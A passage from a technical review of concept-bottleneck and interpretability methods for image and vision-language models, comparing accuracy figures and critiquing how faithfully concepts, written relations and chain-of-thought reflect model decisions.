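The model loses more accuracy in more general use, especially when classes differ in small details. Shi and colleagues suggest that the general list may lack the attributes that separate bird species. On unseen datasets, the model uses every concept with a positive score instead of the top five, so a user who reads five concepts sees only some of the concepts behind the decision.

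The 23.28 percent improvement over existing methods claimed in the abstract is the difference from the average of four earlier models, one of which scored only 18.94 percent. The lead over the best of them, VLG-CBM, is 2.48 points and comes almost entirely from ImageNet.

The team also tested edits by raising the score of every concept that the labels marked as present in a test image. Accuracy rose from 81.74 to 87.06 percent on ImageNet and from 76.46 to 83.16 percent on CUB. When they shuffled which concepts the labels referred to, accuracy fell to 81.08 and 53.54 percent, so the gains depend on which scores are raised. But the labels may also have revealed the class. For the training labels, the detector searches each image only for concepts listed for its true class, the same shortcut as in VLG-CBM. If the team labelled the test images this way, every raised score was evidence for the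 correct class, and the shuffling test does not rule this out. Even so, the edit left 59 percent of the ImageNet errors uncorrected, and on CUB it made about a tenth of the previously correct predictions wrong.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* presents EZPC, a simpler design that uses a single matrix to turn both image and text vectors into concept scores. It loses much less accuracy. In a test that mixed familiar and new classes, EZPC's combined score was 46.5 percent on CUB, compared with 47.4 for CLIP, and 48.1 percent on ImageNet, compared with 53.0 for CLIP. With SigLIP, a stronger backbone, the difference on 100 ImageNet classes was 0.2 points.

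Such small losses are weak evidence that the concepts mean anything, for much the same reason that random scores work in ordinary concept layers. Suppose CLIP describes an image as (1, 2) and a class name as (2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Replacing each pair with its sum and difference gives (3, −1) for the image and (3, 1) for the class name, and the result becomes 9 − 1 = 8. The result doubles for every image and every text, so the order of the classes stays the same whatever the two new scores are called.

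EZPC is trained with two aims, to keep each concept's direction close to CLIP's vector for the concept's name and to reproduce CLIP's predictions. Giving the second aim 100 times as much weight raised the combined score on the 100 ImageNet classes from 68.2 to 69.2 percent. In an example with an Indigo Bunting, however, the same change made the explanation worse by bringing "a whiptail lizard", "a radiator cap" and "a corset" into the ten most important concepts. EZPC is also limited to classification, and its developers describe tasks that require reasoning about images as an open question.

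### Answering from written relations

Yamaguchi and Nishida designed Relational Bottleneck Models for existing general-purpose models that write answers, which neither MM-CBM nor EZPC does. The method needs no training, and they tested it with Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5, in sizes from 4 to 38 billion parameters.

The model first looks at the image and the question and writes up to five relations, such as "pancake, is on, plate". It gives each one an importance score from 0 to 1. It then answers without the image. For each relation r, it calculates how likely every possible next word y is, and combines the results as

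p(y) ∝ p(y | r₁, q)^w₁ × p(y | r₂, q)^w₂ × … × p(y | r₅, q)^w₅.

Here q is the question, and the weights w add up to 1. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, a word scores high only if no relation gives it a very low probability.

The importance scores are easy to misread because a relation with a score of 0 still influences the answer. The method calculates the weights by passing the scores through a softmax, so a score of 1 gives a weight only 2.7 times that of a score of 0. The formula also may not improve accuracy. When Yamaguchi and Nishida gave the model all the relations together as ordinary text, it answered 59 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 53 using the formula.

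The table compares direct answers with answers from the relations. The last row gives CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human captions, and the other rows give accuracy.

| Task | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs (GQA) | 60.7 → 55.0% | 44.2 → 17.4% | 61.4 → 48.0% |
| Reading text in images (TextVQA) | 78.3 → 68.8% | 76.1 → 60.4% | 78.3 → 69.4% |
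| Perception and reasoning (MME) | 89.3 → 69.0% | 84.2 → 64.0% | 87.2 → 71.3% |
| University-level questions (MMMU) | 42.0 → 37.8% | 38.3 → 44.6% | 47.6 → 38.6% |
| Captions (COCO) | 21.0 → 20.8 | 33.1 → 18.9 | 52.9 → 19.0 |

These losses are mostly larger than those of the best concept layers on single tasks. Gemma also did badly on GQA when it reasoned in writing with the image available, so part of its drop there may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match with the reference answer. Its gain on MMMU probably comes from writing something down before answering, since ordinary written reasoning helped it slightly more.

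Larger models did not reliably lose fewer points. On GQA, the loss for InternVL3.5 shrank from 13.9 points with 4 billion parameters to 9.0 with 38 billion. But the largest Qwen model lost 8.3 points, while the medium one lost 5.8.

The final step is a language bottleneck but, as with LLaVA's descriptions in XBM, the model may determine the answer before it writes the text. If the question is what food is on the plate, the text "pancake, is on, plate" already contains the answer. A user can see what text the final step used, but not how the model recognised the pancake.

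### Written reasoning with the image in view

Many general-purpose models can write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. The result looks like a language bottleneck, because a readable text stands between the image and the answer. The difference lies in what the model can use when it answers:

- Written reasoning: p(answer | image, reasoning, question)
- Language bottleneck: p(answer | text, question)

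In the first case, the image remains part of the input, so the model can base its answer on the image instead of the text it wrote. It might write that a traffic light is green and still answer "stop" because the light in the photograph is red. If a user then corrected the sentence, the answer would not change. The image bypasses the readable text, as the extra classifier does in a hybrid concept model.

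Models vary in how much they use this path. In Yamaguchi and Nishida's test with text from other examples, Qwen3-VL-8B kept half of its accuracy on GQA when it still had the image. InternVL3.5-8B kept 60 percent, with accuracy falling from 54.6 to 32.6, but Gemma 3 12B fell from 24.6 to 4.5. Yamaguchi and Nishida conclude that written reasoning has little influence on the answer, which fits the results for the first two models better than those for Gemma.

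The models also responded to good replacement text. When Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote the text, Gemma's accuracy rose by 14.1 points if it could see the image and by only 3.9 if it had to answer from relations alone. As Espinosa Zarlenga found with ordinary classifiers, a model can respond well to edits without a bottleneck.

Irrelevant text is a crude test of faithfulness, because a model that can detect a mismatch between the text and the picture should ignore the text. A more informative test would change one claim, such as the colour of the traffic light, and check whether the answer changes to match.

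Yamaguchi and Nishida also had GPT-5-mini, a model from OpenAI, rate the "faithfulness" of the relations from 1 to 5. These ratings measure only plausibility, because GPT-5-mini has no access to what the answering model relied on.

### Editing a readable copy

Instead of changing a model's design, researchers can train a readable copy of it, edit the copy and transfer the result to the original. Xiong, Dong and colleagues, in *Intervening in Black Box*, presented at ICCV in 2025, do this for image classifiers. Their method, CBM-HNMU, works as follows:

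1. It finds classes that the original network often confuses, such as sword lily and bougainvillea.
2. It extracts the parts of each image that matter in one of the network's hidden layers, and CLIP scores these parts against phrases written by ChatGPT.
3. A weighted sum of the scores learns to imitate the network's outputs for the confused classes. This is the readable copy.
4. On validation images, the method calculates which phrases lower the score of the right class or raise that of a wrong one, and sets the weights of the worst to zero.
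5. The original network trains for ten more rounds to match a combination of the edited copy's predictions for the confused classes and its own earlier predictions for all the others.

Suppose the network gives a photograph a 30 percent chance of belonging to a class outside the confused group. If the edited copy divides the remaining 70 percent between sword lily and bougainvillea in a ratio of 90 to 10, the training targets are 63 and 7 percent.

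The networks became more accurate in every reported test, usually by a point or less. The largest gain was 2.64 points, on CIFAR-10. As a control, the team removed random concepts instead of harmful ones.

| Network | Dataset | Before | Random concepts removed | Harmful concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50 | Flowers-102 | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% |
| NFResNet50 | CUB | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
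| NFResNet50 | Aircraft | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% |
| ViT-Small | Flowers-102 | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
| ViT-Small | CUB | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |
| ViT-Small | Aircraft | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% |

On average, removing harmful concepts added 0.7 points and removing random ones added 0.3. About two fifths of the gain therefore doesn't depend on which concepts the method removes. That part may come from the extra training or from CLIP's knowledge, which the copy passes on to the network. Transferring a copy with no concepts removed would help separate these effects.

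The choice of concepts does seem to matter, but that doesn't show that a particular edit had its intended effect. In one example, the method removed "prominent spadix in the center of the flower" from the copy's evidence for sword lily. Afterwards, the original network relied less on the matching image region and no longer made its mistake. The researchers report no general measurement of whether the network stops using the concepts they remove from the copy.

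The method also selected the concepts to remove automatically, and thirty volunteers then rated whether those concepts were misleading. The finished network is as hard to interpret as before, so a user who wants to check it needs a new copy.

The method depends on a short list of confused classes. Results were fairly stable when these made up less than a quarter of all classes, but when the method covered every class, the copy imitated the original much less accurately and the gain fell sharply. A model that answers open questions has no such list, and Xiong and colleagues tested only classifiers.

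Xiong and colleagues contrast their method with *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), by Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, which makes ordinary networks respond to concept edits without a separate copy. That method trains a probe to read concept scores from a hidden layer. A user changes the scores, and the network continues from features adjusted to match them. This lets users test and correct single concepts through a probe, an ability Koh and colleagues found that probes lacked. According to Xiong and colleagues, each correction applies to only one image, and training the probe requires additional data. The rest of the hidden layer still affects the output, so users can change the decision by editing the probe's scores, but the scores don't fully explain it.

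### Edits when the output is free text

An edit to a classifier succeeds if the class changes as intended. A written answer contains many statements, so an edit should correct the wrong one without changing the others.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues tested edits of this kind by adding a concept layer to Llama 3 8B, an open text-only model from Meta. No short list of concepts can supply everything a model needs to choose its next word, so they placed a second, unreadable layer beside the first. The model could then get all its information from the unreadable layer and bypass the concepts. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to detect the concepts in that layer's output, and trained the layer to make the classifier's predictions as even as possible across the concepts.

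The concepts were the datasets' classes, such as "sport" and "business" for news. Sun and colleagues set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a language model.

| Dataset | Concepts | Text fits, without the extra training | Text fits, with it | Perplexity, ordinary Llama 3 | Perplexity, concept model |
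|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News (AG News) | 4 | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 14 | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

Edits can steer free text, and they work much better when the concepts are kept out of the unreadable layer. Perplexity rose on three of the four datasets and nearly doubled on the Yelp reviews. Sun and colleagues consider the differences too small to matter, since perplexity can reach about 500 for text that isn't fluent. In another test, they built a chatbot with separate concepts for harmless and harmful replies, and its replies followed the setting 91 percent of the time.

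These edits set the topic or tone of a whole text. Correcting an answer about a photograph would mean changing one detail, such as the colour of a car. A score for the overall topic can't show whether the other details stayed the same. The model also lacks a true bottleneck, because the extra training keeps only a few known concepts out of the unreadable layer, and everything else the model writes about still passes through it.

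The versions that only classify texts have no unreadable layer, and they came within about half a point of an ordinary RoBERTa model on all four datasets. Part of this result comes from a training step that sets a text's score to zero for any concept from another class. The step added about 3.5 points, but it also trains the model to produce concept scores that reveal the class. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), another text-only design, places concept layers at several depths of the network, whereas many earlier models have a single concept stage near the output.

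For models that take images, the closest experiment uses sparse autoencoders, the networks that M-CBM uses to find nameable features. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained them on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, with 8,192 features each. They gave the model a plain white image, added one feature to the encoder's vectors at every position, and asked the model what it saw:

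new vector = old vector + α × feature.

α sets the strength of the change. For one feature, the model described thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries. The usual method, which describes the photographs that activate a feature most, had produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", probably because birds often appear in photographs of branches.

To check the descriptions, the team had an image generator draw them and measured how often the drawings activated the feature more than random photographs did. Steering scored 67.5 percent for Gemma 3 and 65.5 percent for InternVL3, compared with 50 percent for guessing and between 72 and 79 percent for the usual method. Combining the two methods scored highest, at 79 to 84 percent. Adding random directions worked much less well than adding real features, which is good evidence that the features influence the text.

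The aim, however, was to name features, not to correct answers. A white image contains nothing that could contradict the added feature. In a real photograph of a red car, adding a feature for "blue" would compete with the evidence for red, because the original vectors remain. Removing the feature for "red" might not work either, if the colour is also present in other features or in the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Removing one feature leaves the language model with almost all the information about the image, whereas setting TAB's weights to zero leaves it with none.

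Passing on only the autoencoder's reconstruction would make the features a real bottleneck, but it would reduce accuracy somewhat. The bottleneck would also be hard to read. Gemma 3's encoder produces 4,096 vectors per image, so even with ten active features in each, a user would have 40,960 values to read for one photograph.
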